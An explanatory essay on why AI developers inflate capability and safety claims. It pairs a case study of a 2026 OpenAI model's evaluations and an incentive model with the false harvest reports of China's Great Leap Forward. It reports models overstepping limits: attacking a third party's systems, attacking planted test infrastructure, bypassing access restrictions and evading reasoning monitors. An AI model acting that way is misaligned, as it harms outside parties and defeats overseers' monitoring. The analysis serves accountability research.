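# Incentives for Inflating Capability and Safety Claims in AI Development

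## What AI developers report, and who relies on it

Companies that develop advanced AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also produce much of the published evidence about how well those systems perform, how dangerous they could become and how well their safeguards work. Customers, investors, insurers, governments and the companies' own executives rely on these reports to make decisions. The people who write the reports often stand to gain or lose from what the reports contain. This gives them a reason to inflate their claims, which means reporting something more favourable to themselves than what they know or could easily find out.

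Suppose an insurance company wants software that fills in claim forms and updates customer records, and a manager has to choose an AI model. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for a model it released in September 2026, reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took roughly 40 minutes per task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took roughly 75 minutes. The manager multiplies the 35 minutes saved by the number of forms the company handles in a year and signs the contract. But OpenAI chose which results to publish, and the manager doesn't know how closely the test tasks resemble insurance forms. A trial on the company's own forms would help, and some customers do run their own tests. The makers of Devin, a coding agent, tried Astra on an internal benchmark and liked the result. OpenAI included their praise in the same announcement, so other customers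 learn about even this outside test from OpenAI.

OSWorld is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare AI systems. The score of 72.6% is a capability claim, a statement about what an AI system can do. Developers also make safety claims, which are statements that a system, a safeguard or a company's practice keeps a risk within a stated limit. OpenAI made one in *Path to Astra* (2026), a post published two days before Astra's full test results, when it said it believed Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release under its own policy. The manager could test a capability claim in a week with a pile of old forms. Testing a safety claim would take skilled attackers, and probably access that OpenAI does not give to customers.

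### From the training run to the boardroom

Reports about Astra circulated within OpenAI long before any customer saw one. During ExploitGym, an earlier test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents had compromised a third party's systems, in what the company calls the Hugging Face incident. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, and held back certain larger runs, meant for future versions, for longer. It restarted a large run on August 28. Soon after the incident, OpenAI also concluded that Astra might reach the highest level of hacking ability in its safety policy, and tightened security around the model again.

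Decisions like these start with the staff who run the tests, who see long transcripts of a model working through a task. Much of that detail is lost as the results pass to managers and executives. For one test, OpenAI simulated its own engineers' use of Astra on more than 54,000 coding tasks, and labelled misbehaviour, such as using privileged access without clear approval, by judging the model's written reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the result as about 53% fewer of the more serious flags than for Sol. A manager who receives that percentage cannot read 54,000 transcripts and has to trust the testers on what counted as a flag, and an executive who hears it from the manager has to trust both of them.

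Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group made up of leaders from different parts of the company recommends the level and type of safeguards. Company leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, recommends in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) that OpenAI take away leadership's power to override the group. Even if leadership lost that power, the board would still rely on other people to test the model and, presumably, to summarise the results.

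The Preparedness Framework is an example of a safety framework, a published policy in which a developer specifies which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve frameworks contained capability thresholds, and nine set conditions for halting deployment. All twelve described some form of accountability, such as oversight by a board or by outsiders.

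A threshold is a value at which a report changes the reporter's reward, penalty or duties. OpenAI's framework has two for each main category of risk. A model at the High threshold must have adequate safeguards before release. At the Critical threshold it must have them during development as well, whether or not the company plans to release it. For cybersecurity, either of two abilities makes a model Critical:

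- without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws and build working exploits for them, at all levels of severity, in many well-defended critical systems;
- from nothing more than a high-level goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish.

Neither definition contains a number, so the company's own employees judge how many systems count as "many" and how well defended those systems must be. The Future of Life Institute found similar gaps across the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which sometimes lack quantitative thresholds and clear decision authority.

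OpenAI announced on September 1 that Astra met the Critical threshold, and it has described how it reached that judgement. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. That score may partly reflect contamination, the presence of test tasks or answers in a model's training data. The testers therefore built a new set from 20 serious vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, all of which had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that were not in the set. Experts then tested it against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it built working attacks on both. OpenAI's claim is stronger because the testers questioned the perfect score and ran a new test.

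### From the company to everyone else

Two days later OpenAI published Astra's system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and safeguards at release. It is long and technical, and some of the results are unfavourable to OpenAI. One of the company's main protections is monitoring its models' written reasoning. OpenAI reports that Astra controls this reasoning better than Sol does, and that it can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers ask it to carry out sabotage.

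Many people learn what is in such a card secondhand. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews these cards at length, covered the one for the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He highlighted the statement that it was the first model OpenAI had released externally at the High threshold for AI self-improvement, and he gave the company credit for admitting it. OpenAI's launch announcement for the model, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, is written for other readers and opens with a claim of better results from fewer tokens, the units of text by which developers meter use.

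Developers also write documents for regulators. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The California law requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. Such frameworks began as voluntary promises but now also serve as evidence of whether a company obeys the law. In Europe, OpenAI also produces model reports, and according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, it commits to reconsidering those for its most capable models at least every six months.

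Investors and insurers have money at stake but little information to rely on. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) list both groups, along with users and policymakers, among those who need a reliable way to verify that promised safeguards exist. Publishing everything would not solve the problem, in their view, because many of the details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. The material that companies do publish seldom lets outsiders determine the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result.

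Third-party evaluators, which are outside bodies that test a model, usually on terms agreed with the developer, see more than other outsiders. One is SecureBio, which studies biological risks. SecureBio reports in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) that it got access to the model on October 26, sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the public release. It found that a safeguard inside an early variant of the model hardly worked. OpenAI supplied an updated variant, which passed the same test. SecureBio kept control of its methods and published its findings in its own name. Other evaluators' results are published in the developer's document. For example, OpenAI included sections on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research in the Astra card. Brundage and colleagues note that developers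 can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on non-public information, so the choice of evaluator and the terms of access matter a great deal.

### One test result, reported in several ways

A report is inflated when it departs from what the reporter knows, or could easily find out, in the direction that benefits the reporter. The reporter is the person or body that makes the report, and the recipient is whoever uses it to make a decision. A single result from the Astra card can illustrate the difference between inflation and several things that resemble it.

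The test grew out of the Hugging Face incident. In ExploitGym, a model proves that it has broken into a target by retrieving a hidden string of text, called a flag. OpenAI took some of the hardest problems and planted a second flag in the equipment around the test, which the model was not supposed to attack. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on that equipment in 55.4% of cases. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of cases. OpenAI cautions that the test involves two planted services in unusually difficult challenges and does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use. On September 9, six days after publication, the company expanded its discussion of such limitations.

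The same test seems to appear in two other OpenAI documents. In its September 1 post, OpenAI gives Sol's rate as 56% and adds that the figures describe test conditions, not normal use. In the launch announcement, it gives 48% for Sol and 0% for Astra. Different settings may explain the difference between Sol's two rates. But the passage in the announcement doesn't include the warning about test conditions, so the manager at the insurance company, who has no reason to open a system card, reads the 0% without it.

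Suppose staff at a different developer have two test results. Their model never attacked the bait, but in a related test it tried to get around an access restriction or a similar warning in 19% of runs. (OpenAI published rates of 19% for Astra and 64% for Sol on a test of this kind.) An accurate report would say that the model never attacked the bait, describe the two planted services, and include the 19% figure.

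Suppose first that the zero is wrong because a fault in the logging software hid a few attacks, and that the team published the figure in good faith. This is an honest error, which is common in documents of such length. OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, after finding that it had misconfigured the test. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected charts that carried the wrong model's name. Honest errors should sometimes favor the model and sometimes count against it, and an honest developer corrects the ones it finds. If a developer's mistakes nearly always make its model look better and a simple check would have caught them, the definition applies, because the developer could easily have found out that its claims were wrong.

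The team is being optimistic about what the result means when it writes that it expects the model to respect limits in everyday work too. Two planted services are weak evidence for that, but the team believes it and presents it as an expectation. The belief is harder to hold sincerely with the 19% figure on file. If the team could settle the question with another day of testing but prefers not to, it has moved from optimism to inflation.

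The developer might also publish the zero and leave out the 19%, in which case every published figure would be true. Some selective disclosure is unavoidable, since no company can print every transcript and some details would help attackers. It becomes inflation when the published part supports a conclusion that the reporter knows the full results would not support. For example, it would be inflation to put the heading "Our model stays within its authority" above the zero alone, even though no number was falsified.

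Inflation becomes fraud when a developer reports a figure it knows is false and intends the customer to rely on it. For example, a developer might report 0% to win a contract when its logs show attacks on the bait in 5% of runs. Much inflation falls short of fraud, either because each sentence is literally true or because the reporter deliberately avoided learning the answer.

A developer might gain by overstating an ability to customers and understating it in a safety assessment. A high score on a hacking benchmark, for example, attracts customers who want to find flaws in their own software, but the same ability can push a model over a threshold that brings delay and expense. OpenAI's declaration that Astra was Critical went partly against its interest, since the company delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened safeguards. That makes the declaration somewhat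 more believable, but the label also shows the market how powerful the model is.

A customer who reads that a model attacked the bait in 0% of cases can't tell from that figure whether the developer was careful, mistaken, hopeful, selective or dishonest. When do such reports mislead the people who use them to make decisions, and what prevents this?

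## Why reports are inflated: a model of the incentives

Suppose a developer tests a new AI system and concludes that it deserves a score of 70 out of 100 on a benchmark. A simple economic model shows what determines the score the developer will publish.

Call the true score x and the published score r. Each extra point in the report is worth g to the developer, through sales, funding or prestige. Exaggeration also has a cost, because someone has to make the figure look plausible, staff may object, and most people dislike lying. Let this cost be (k/2)(r − x)², where k is larger for developers that find distortion harder. A small exaggeration costs little, but doubling it quadruples the cost. Finally, an auditor checks the report with probability p and fines the developer f for each point of overstatement. A developer that overstates its score can therefore expect a payoff of

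gr − (k/2)(r − x)² − pf(r − x).

Raising the report a little brings in g per point. It also adds pf per point in expected fines and k(r − x) per point in distortion costs. The developer does best to stop where the gain equals the two costs, at g = pf + k(r − x), which rearranges to

r − x = (g − pf)/k.

Once pf reaches g, even the smallest exaggeration loses money and the developer reports the truth.

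If g = 10, k = 2 and f = 20, a developer whose true score is 70 overstates it by 5 points when nobody checks. If the auditor checks one report in five (p = 0.2), the expected fine is 4 per point, the overstatement is (10 − 4)/2 = 3, and the developer publishes 73. If the auditor checks half of all reports (p = 0.5), the expected fine is 10 per point, which cancels the gain, and the developer publishes 70. The overstatement doesn't depend on the true score, so with p at 0.2 a developer with a poor system worth 40 publishes 43, and one with an excellent system worth 90 publishes 93.

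The cost of distortion can come from sources other than the law. *Truth and Deception* (2026) contains a similar model, in which the cost is proportional to the square of the bias. The sender may face this cost because they do business with the receiver, share performance metrics with the receiver inside one organisation, or feel bad about misleading people. The sender must also use a language that cannot convey every feature of the facts. A higher cost makes the sender's reports less biased, but the sender also passes on more of the random noise in the language, so a less inflated report isn't always much more informative.

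Checks can also come from outside the law. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) models journalists who monitor whether developers make safe products and tell users, who can then refuse to adopt the unsafe ones. The journalists' monitoring would then determine p, and the developer's lost business would be f.

### Thresholds and rivals

Many rewards depend on reaching a threshold. Suppose a large customer offers a contract worth 9 to any developer that reports 70 or more. If p is still 0.5, the developer would tell the truth without this offer. With a true score of 68, it can get the contract by adding 2 points. The ordinary gain from those points and the expected fine on them cancel out, which leaves a distortion cost of 4, less than the contract is worth. At a true score of 67, the distortion cost would be 9 and the developer would break even. At 66 it would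 be 16, so the developer reports 66 and loses the contract.

Every developer with a true score between 67 and 70 therefore reports exactly 70. A chart of the published scores would show a spike at 70 and a gap just below it. In general the gap is √(2B/k) points wide, where B is the lump sum, so a larger lump sum and lower distortion costs both widen it. The customer can tell from the spike that some developers have exaggerated, but not which ones.

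Raising the fine per point narrows the gap but can't close it. A developer with a true score of 69.9 has to overstate by only a tenth of a point to pass, so its fine would be trivial next to the contract. A fixed penalty for any false claim to have passed would work better. If the auditor checks half of all reports, that penalty has to be at least 18 to offset a prize of 9.

When a reward depends on staying below a threshold, reports pile up just under it, as pollution readings can beneath a legal limit. Dangerous-capability thresholds in safety frameworks create this incentive because a developer that stays below them avoids extra duties. According to *Private Languages* (2026), accounting research by Guttman and colleagues showed in 2006 how the cost of departing from a fixed reference point produces kinks in companies' reports at prominent thresholds. In the newer paper's model, senders'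 costs depend on a reference point that outsiders cannot observe, and the kinks smooth out. An analyst who finds no spike at a threshold therefore can't conclude that everyone reported honestly.

Competition increases inflation. Customers choosing between two developers care about the difference between them, so a developer that looks weaker has more to gain from each point. Suppose every point by which a rival's report exceeds a developer's true score adds 1 to that developer's g. Two developers both have true scores of 70, and p is back at 0.2. The first publishes 73. The second now gains 13 per point instead of 10, so it inflates by (13 − 4)/2 = 4.5 points and publishes 74.5. The first revises its report to 75.25, and the two keep raising their figures by smaller and smaller steps until both report 76. They are still tied, but each now overstates its score by 6 points, twice as much as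 it would have without a rival. If each point of the rival's report added 2 to g instead of 1, the escalation would never end, because each revision would be 3 points above the rival's last report. In *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations*, Fan, Xiong and Zhou (2016) describe a real contest of this sort over grain yields in China's Great Leap Forward.

Stricter checks reduce exaggeration, but a level of checking that is just enough to keep a developer honest on its own may not be enough when a rival is dishonest. At p = 0.5, two honest developers have no reason to start exaggerating. But if one overstates by 4 points anyway, perhaps because its managers don't expect a check, the other does best to overstate by 2.

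Competition can also help the recipient when the competitors report on the same fact. *Competition in Costly Talk* (2021) analyses two such competitors, who report to one decision maker and both bear costs for misreporting. How each one misreports depends directly on the other's payoffs and costs, and in almost every situation both tell the truth some of the time. The decision maker can compare their reports and sometimes learns the whole truth. AI developers mostly report on their own systems, so a customer with announcements from two developers usually has only one report on each system.

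### Can the recipient subtract the inflation?

An investor who knows g, k, p and f can work out that the developer has added 3 points and subtract them from 73 to get the true score of 70. The developer still has a reason to exaggerate, because if it published an honest 70, the investor would subtract 3 and conclude that the true score was 67. So the developer keeps exaggerating to its own detriment, even though it deceives nobody. In practice, an audience probably includes some people who subtract and others who believe the published score, and so overestimate the true one by 3 points. According to *Private Languages*, Kartik and colleagues studied this kind of mixed audience in 2007.

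Subtraction works less well when developers differ in ways the investor can't see. Suppose a careless developer has k = 2 and inflates by 3 points, while a scrupulous one has k = 6 and inflates by 1. The careless developer's system has a true score of 70 and a published score of 73. The scrupulous developer's system is better, with a true score of 71, but its published score is 72. An investor who knows only that developers inflate by 2 points on average subtracts 2 from each published score, gets 71 and 70, and puts money into the worse system. The correction is right on average, but it takes too little off the careless developer's score and too much off the scrupulous developer's.

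Economists have reached similar results in more general settings. Hafalir and Menzies (2022) study an employer and a worker who bears some cost for lying. If the employer knows that this cost is high enough, the ideal contract is possible. If only the worker knows the cost, some lying occurs even when both sides respond as well as they can to each other. They also suggest that the spread of incentive contracts could start a vicious circle, because workers learn from such contracts that the employer doesn't trust them, and may find lying easier when they feel distrusted. In the model here, an employer who raised g would then also lower k.

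Information can be lost even if the recipient understands the reporter's incentives perfectly. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) analyses workers whose supervisors judge them subjectively. The economist Robin Hanson explains the model in *Why Yes Men* with a boss who needs to estimate some number, such as the best setting for a machine. The boss has a rough estimate, and an employee can get a better one by working hard. Nobody will ever learn the true number, so the boss can reward hard work only by paying the employee more when their two estimates are close. This gives the employee a reason to study the machine, but also to find out what the boss thinks.

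For example, suppose the boss's own estimate is 60. One employee measures 70, hears a rumour that the boss favours 58, and reports the midpoint, 64. Another measures 66, hears that the boss favours 62, and also reports 64. The boss knows that employees shade their answers and can correct for this on average, but doesn't know which rumour each employee heard, so a report of 64 could mean 70 or 66. As Fan and colleagues summarise the result, a rational supervisor who allows for the distortion avoids systematically biased decisions but still loses information. Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay in order to keep its workers honest.

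Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, dispute that firms face this choice. They show that the right contract can make the worker both put in effort and report truthfully, so the loss of information comes from the contracts firms use, not from incentive pay itself. Hanson objects that a boss in Prendergast's model should hide any opinion until the employee has finished, since an employee who already knows what the boss thinks has no reason to work. But real bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions obvious. Hanson suggests that these bosses' own superiors may judge them partly by whether their subordinates agree with them, in which case a boss may prefer agreement to accuracy.

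A recipient may also want to believe the report. In 1958 China's vice premier for agriculture made an allowance for false local reports and still estimated a harvest of 425 million tons, when the actual figure was about 200 million. Fan and colleagues think Mao Zedong failed to correct fully for the inflation, probably because of his own wishful thinking. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) offers a theory of how this could happen. In its model, people feel better now when their future looks good, so they choose how to interpret and remember public signals about it, which can lead a whole organisation into denial. A superior who wants to believe good news subtracts too little from it. He is also likely to reward the people who bring it, which raises g and makes the next report more inflated.

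### Measures that stop measuring

So far we have assumed that the true score is fixed and that the developer either reports it accurately or overstates it. But people can also change what the score means, and then an accurate report can mislead as badly as a false one.

The best-known statement of this problem comes from Charles Goodhart, an economist who was advising the Bank of England. In *Whither Now?* (1997), Goodhart recalls that in 1970 he and his colleagues found a fairly stable relationship between the demand for money and other parts of the economy. The Bank used this work as one argument for ending its direct controls on lending and relying on interest rates instead. Within a couple of years, the relationship had broken down for the broad measure of money that the Bank preferred, though it held for a narrower one. Goodhart puts much of the blame on the policy change, after which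 banks competed so hard for deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they borrowed. In most developed countries, the measure that broke down most was the one the central bank had chosen as its indicator. This led Goodhart to remark in 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when the authorities put pressure on it for purposes of control. He meant it as a joke, and the more famous version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is Marilyn Strathern's, from 1997. Goodhart's entry on *Goodhart's law* (2018) adds that authorities often want to show that they have met their targets, and may overlook manipulation to claim success.

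The American psychologist Donald Campbell arrived at a similar law in the 1970s by studying social programmes. The more officials use a quantitative indicator to make decisions, he argued, the more people will try to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. In Texarkana, schools hired contractors to teach struggling children and paid them according to each child's gain in test scores. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test, and defended this by saying that the agreed goal was to raise scores on that test. Campbell thought achievement tests could be good indicators under normal teaching, but lost their value once the scores became the goal. He also compared Chicago's vote count with its census. Officials took elaborate precautions to protect the vote count and very few to protect the census, yet people trusted the census more,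 and Campbell thought they were right to. Jobs, money and power depended on the votes, while hardly anyone had used the census to make political decisions until shortly before he wrote.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines how employers should respond when they can measure only part of a job. It begins with proposals to pay teachers according to test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking to concentrate on the basic skills tested, and one teacher in South Carolina had gone further and given her geography students the answers to a statewide test. The paper's general result is that an employer should offer weaker incentives for one activity when the other activities competing for the worker's attention are harder to measure.

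In an extreme case, it is best to offer no performance bonus at all. Suppose a homeowner hires a builder and can measure how quickly the builder works but not how carefully, and a careless job is worth nothing however fast it is. If the homeowner pays extra for speed, the builder puts all their effort into speed and the job is worthless. If the homeowner pays a fixed wage, the builder will still do some work and will divide it between speed and care as the homeowner asks. The proof assumes that people will do some work without a bonus, which seems reasonable for many professionals.

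Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend that employers give easily measured tasks to one worker and the remaining tasks to another. An AI company following this advice would pay its safety testers a fixed salary and keep them away from work where bonuses depend on benchmark scores or release dates. This would lower g for the people who write safety reports, so there would be less inflation for auditors to catch.

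### How the direction changes with the recipient

The sign of g depends on who will read the report. If a developer has to delay a release after reporting strong hacking ability, each point it reports costs it money, and g is negative. With the same numbers as before, except that g is negative and the fine is for understatement, the developer would understate by 3 points. This is also inflation, because it benefits the developer. A company whose system truly scores 70 for hacking might tell a defence ministry 73 and a regulator 67.

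The table shows the likely direction of the incentives for five recipients. Most entries are inferences from what each recipient can give or take away.

| Recipient | Useful ability | Dangerous ability |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | Overstate, to raise money at a higher price (inference) | Unclear: danger suggests a powerful system, but also lawsuits and delays (inference) |
| Customers | Overstate, to win sales (some evidence: OpenAI opened its announcement of GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, with better results from fewer tokens) | Usually understate, but overstate to buyers who want to test their own security (inference) |
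| Regulators | Little to gain either way, unless general ability triggers duties (inference) | Understate, if a threshold brings duties or delay (inference; OpenAI's declaration that GPT-6 Astra was Critical is evidence against) |
| Boards | Overstate, if managers' budgets or pay depend on progress (inference) | Understate, if the truth would hold up a release (inference) |
| Governments that fund defence | Overstate, to win contracts (inference) | Overstate, where the dangerous ability is what the buyer wants (inference) |

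The evidence in the customers' row is weak because it shows only what OpenAI expected customers to care about, not that the results were inflated. The entry for regulators also simplifies a good deal, since a claim of danger can bring publicity, which a company may decide is worth the extra duties.

Developers usually have an incentive to overstate their safeguards to all five recipients, since few of them want to hear that a safeguard has failed. Improving the safeguards may earn developers less than overstating them. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that provides a language model to several competing firms, which build products on it. Competition generally pushes those firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, but the provider may invest too little because it doesn't receive the full value of what it spends. If customers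 can't tell a safe model from one that only has a reassuring report, the provider has even less reason to spend money on the safeguards and more reason to spend it on the report.

Recipients can catch a company giving different answers to different audiences by comparing what it told each of them. The defence ministry and the regulator in the example above would find a 6-point gap without running any tests. Companies can make the comparison harder by using different tests, settings or wording for each audience, though they may have innocent reasons to do so. A reader who noticed that OpenAI had published two different rates for Sol's attacks on the planted services would still need to find out which settings the company had used.

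## China's Great Leap Forward: rival officials and false harvests

In 1958 Mao Zedong, the leader of China's Communist Party, launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise the country quickly. The Party merged farms into large communes and moved millions of peasants into industry, believing that those who stayed behind would grow much more grain. Harvests shrank, but local officials reported large increases. The central government used these false figures to decide how much grain to take from the peasants, and at least 16 million people died in a famine between 1959 and 1961.

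### Purges and record harvests

In 1956 Premier Zhou Enlai and other senior officials worried about a "blind advance" in collective farming and displeased Mao by calling for a slowdown, according to *Re-examining the History of the Great Famine in China* (2016). At a series of conferences in 1958, Mao attacked Zhou and the economic planner Chen Yun for "rightist conservatism" until both confessed their mistakes. The Party ousted several cautious provincial leaders, including Pan Fusheng of Henan. Mao promoted Ke Qingshi, a strong supporter, to the Politburo, the Party's leading committee.

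Junior officials had received a harsher warning from the Anti-Rightist Campaign, which the Party began in June 1957. The Party branded nearly half a million people as enemies and sent many of them to labour camps. *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025) reports that in 83 counties with suitable records, government officials made up 60% of the victims on average. Criticising the state's grain purchases was one of the main reasons people were targeted. In terms of the previous section's model, the fine now fell on honest reports of a poor harvest instead of false reports of a good one.

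Mao also encouraged provinces, counties and townships to compete with one another. On June 8, 1958, a commune in Henan announced that it had harvested 2,015 jin of wheat per mu, or about 15 tonnes per hectare. China's average grain yield that year was about 1.6 tonnes per hectare. Fan and colleagues list the records that followed, some of which appear below.

| Date in 1958 | Crop | Province | Jin per mu | Tonnes per hectare |
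|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 8 | Wheat | Henan | 2,015 | 15 |
| June 18 | Wheat | Hubei | 4,353 | 33 |
| June 30 | Wheat | Hebei | 5,103 | 38 |
| September 22 | Wheat | Qinghai | 8,585 | 64 |
| July 12 | Rice | Fujian | 3,275 | 25 |
| September 5 | Rice | Guangdong | 60,437 | 453 |

The Guangdong record would mean 45 kilograms of rice from every square metre. People called such claims "sputniks", after the Soviet satellite, and the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, celebrated them in hundreds of articles. In its pages, He and Wu found 1,888 high-yield figures from 865 counties.

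Officials inflated the harvests of whole provinces as well as single fields. Shandong reported 50 million tonnes of grain for 1958 but harvested 12.3 million, an overstatement of 307.8%. Jilin had the smallest overstatement, 13.4%, reporting 6 million tonnes and harvesting 5.3 million. It specialised in heavy industry, so its officials probably had less to gain from reporting a record grain harvest. All 22 provinces for which Fan and colleagues have figures overstated their output. Together they reported about 417 million tonnes and harvested about 186 million.

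Even after discounting these figures, the vice premier for agriculture guaranteed at least 375 million tonnes, nearly twice the real national harvest.

### From false reports to famine

The reports caused most of their harm through procurement, the state's compulsory purchase of grain. From 1955 to 1957, the government based each area's obligations on its past yields. In 1958 it began basing them on the harvest it expected, and local officials had to buy 80 to 90% of the surplus.

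Suppose a village harvests 100 tonnes of grain and needs 70 for food, seed and animals, and the state buys 85% of any surplus. If the village's leaders report the harvest honestly, the surplus is 30 tonnes, so the state buys 25.5 and the village keeps 74.5. If they report 150 tonnes, the reported surplus is 80, so the state buys 68 and the village keeps 32, less than half of what it needs. Officials who had announced a record harvest could not admit that the grain didn't exist, so they accused farmers of hiding it. According to He and Wu, officials ransacked homes, interrogated the heads of households and withheld rations.

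The central government based other decisions on the same figures. Its leaders worried about what to do with so much grain, and Mao proposed planting less. The area sown with grain fell from 128 million hectares in 1958 to 116 million in 1959. The 1959 harvest was 15% smaller than the previous one, but procurement rose by 10% or 14.5% (Fan and colleagues give both figures). China's net grain exports that year were 4.16 million tonnes, the most in any year of the 1950s and 1960s. That grain would have fed 25 million people for a year at 165 kilograms each, the official minimum ration for city adults who did little work.

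In July 1959, at a Party meeting in Lushan, the defence minister Peng Dehuai gave Mao a long letter that criticised the campaign and the false yields. The letter did not mention famine, but Mao still purged him, and local officials went on reporting high yields and hiding deaths. In Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan, at least a million people died between October 1959 and April 1960 while local leaders tried to stop refugees from leaving. Mao learned of this only on October 24, 1960. He then sent colleagues around the country to investigate, and asked his security guards to visit their home villages and report what they saw.

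Liu Shaoqi, the Party's second-ranking leader, spent two months in his home region of Hunan in early 1961 and found out how bad the famine was. The government then reversed most of its policies. It imported 5.8 million tonnes of grain in 1961, up from 66,000 in 1960. Fan and colleagues estimate that the famine killed 4.1 million people in 1959, 10.1 million in 1960 and 2.1 million in 1961.

Other estimates of the toll are higher. In *Great Leap into Famine*, Ó Gráda (2011) cites estimates of 18 to 32.5 million by demographers and doubts the historian Frank Dikötter's minimum of 45 million. The totals depend heavily on the death rate that researchers assume would have been normal. China had roughly 600 million people, so raising that assumed rate by one death per thousand people a year lowers the three-year toll by almost 2 million. Dikötter assumes a normal rate of 10 per thousand, which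 Ó Gráda considers implausibly low.

### The loss of independent sources

A ruler who distrusts officials can usually get information elsewhere. In an open market, a poor harvest raises the price of grain whatever officials say, and merchants make money by finding out where grain is short. But China had closed its private grain markets in 1953, leaving the state as the only legal buyer and seller. The state also set prices, so they couldn't rise when grain was short.

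The Party owned the press, which printed the claims of record harvests. The National Bureau of Statistics had no field offices and relied on local bureaus, which local leaders controlled. Its director, Xue Muqiao, wrote in his memoirs that he had advised provincial statisticians to report whatever pleased their leaders, but to keep the genuine figures in case the central government later asked for them. Leaders from Beijing regularly toured the countryside, but local officials staged what they saw. Ó Gráda adds that China had no all-knowing secret police like the Soviet Union's, and that even the China experts at the British embassy had no idea what was happening.

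The central government also gave up one of its own sources of information about food shortages. Before 1958, provincial officials needed its permission to sell extra grain back to hungry peasants, so a request was a sign of trouble. A reform that year let provinces make these sales without permission once they had delivered their quota.

The newspapers, statistical bureaus and inspection tours still existed, but they all repeated what local leaders wanted to report, so a minister who compared them would have learned nothing from their agreement.

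### Inferring knowledge from action

Researchers can no longer ask the officials what they knew, and many of the officials' written reports were false. Fan and colleagues therefore study what officials did with the grain they controlled. The central government decided how much to move out of each province. From 1958, provincial officials decided how much of the remainder to sell back to peasants who had run short. Central officials who knew that a province was starving and wanted to help would take less grain from it, and provincial officials in the same position would sell more back. The year in which each level of government first responded to the famine therefore suggests when its officials knew about it.

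During the floods of 1954, when the central government did know of the disaster, it cut Hubei's grain procurement from 1.95 million tonnes to 1.5 million. Hubei had sent 0.37 million tonnes to other provinces the year before, and now it received 0.45 million.

The researchers apply this idea to provincial data from 1954 to 1966. In simplified form, they estimate

yᵢₜ = Σₛ βₛ(Fᵢₜ × Dₛ) + controls + province effects + year effects.

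Here yᵢₜ is the grain that left province i in year t, compared with its average for 1955–57, and Fᵢₜ is the severity of the famine there. Dₛ equals 1 in year s and 0 otherwise, so βₛ measures how strongly the flow of grain responded to the famine in that year. The controls include population, procurement and rainfall. The researchers repeat the analysis with the grain sold back to peasants as y. They measure severity in four ways: lost harvests, official death rates, the number of people born in each year, and child deaths from a survey of about 460,000 women.

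When lost harvests are the measure, the estimates show by how many tonnes each flow changed for every 100 tonnes that a province's harvest fell below its 1955–57 average.

| Year | Moved out of the province | Sold back to peasants |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | −28 | +22 |
| 1956 | −29 | +26 |
| 1958 | −3 (not distinguishable from zero) | +13 |
| 1959 | +4 (not distinguishable from zero) | +15 |
| 1960 | −4 (not distinguishable from zero) | +11 |
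| 1961 | −12 | +5 |

Provincial officials responded to lost harvests in each of these years. The central government responded in 1954 and 1956, stopped in 1958, and did not respond again until 1961. Provincial officials therefore knew harvests were bad, and acted on that knowledge, while deliberately reporting good ones. They also concealed the help they gave. Li Xiannian, a vice premier at the time, later said that local officials commonly used grain from local stores without telling the central government.

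The evidence is weaker for some of the other measures. With official death rates, the provinces' response in 1959 is no longer distinguishable from zero once the researchers adjust for differences in political radicalism. More grain left the provinces with higher official death rates that year, but this could be because the loss of grain caused the deaths. Fan and colleagues circulated the paper as a preliminary draft in 2016, and it does not seem to have been published since.

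A more serious difficulty is that a government indifferent to the famine would have moved grain in the same way as one unaware of it. Fan and colleagues reply that peasants were the Party's base, that Mao knew famines had helped bring down dynasties, and that he eventually changed course. The cut in sown area is better evidence of ignorance, because even a ruler indifferent to peasants' lives would want their grain. But Mao proposed the cut in 1958, so it is evidence only of what he believed then, not of what he knew in 1960.

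### How much did the leaders know?

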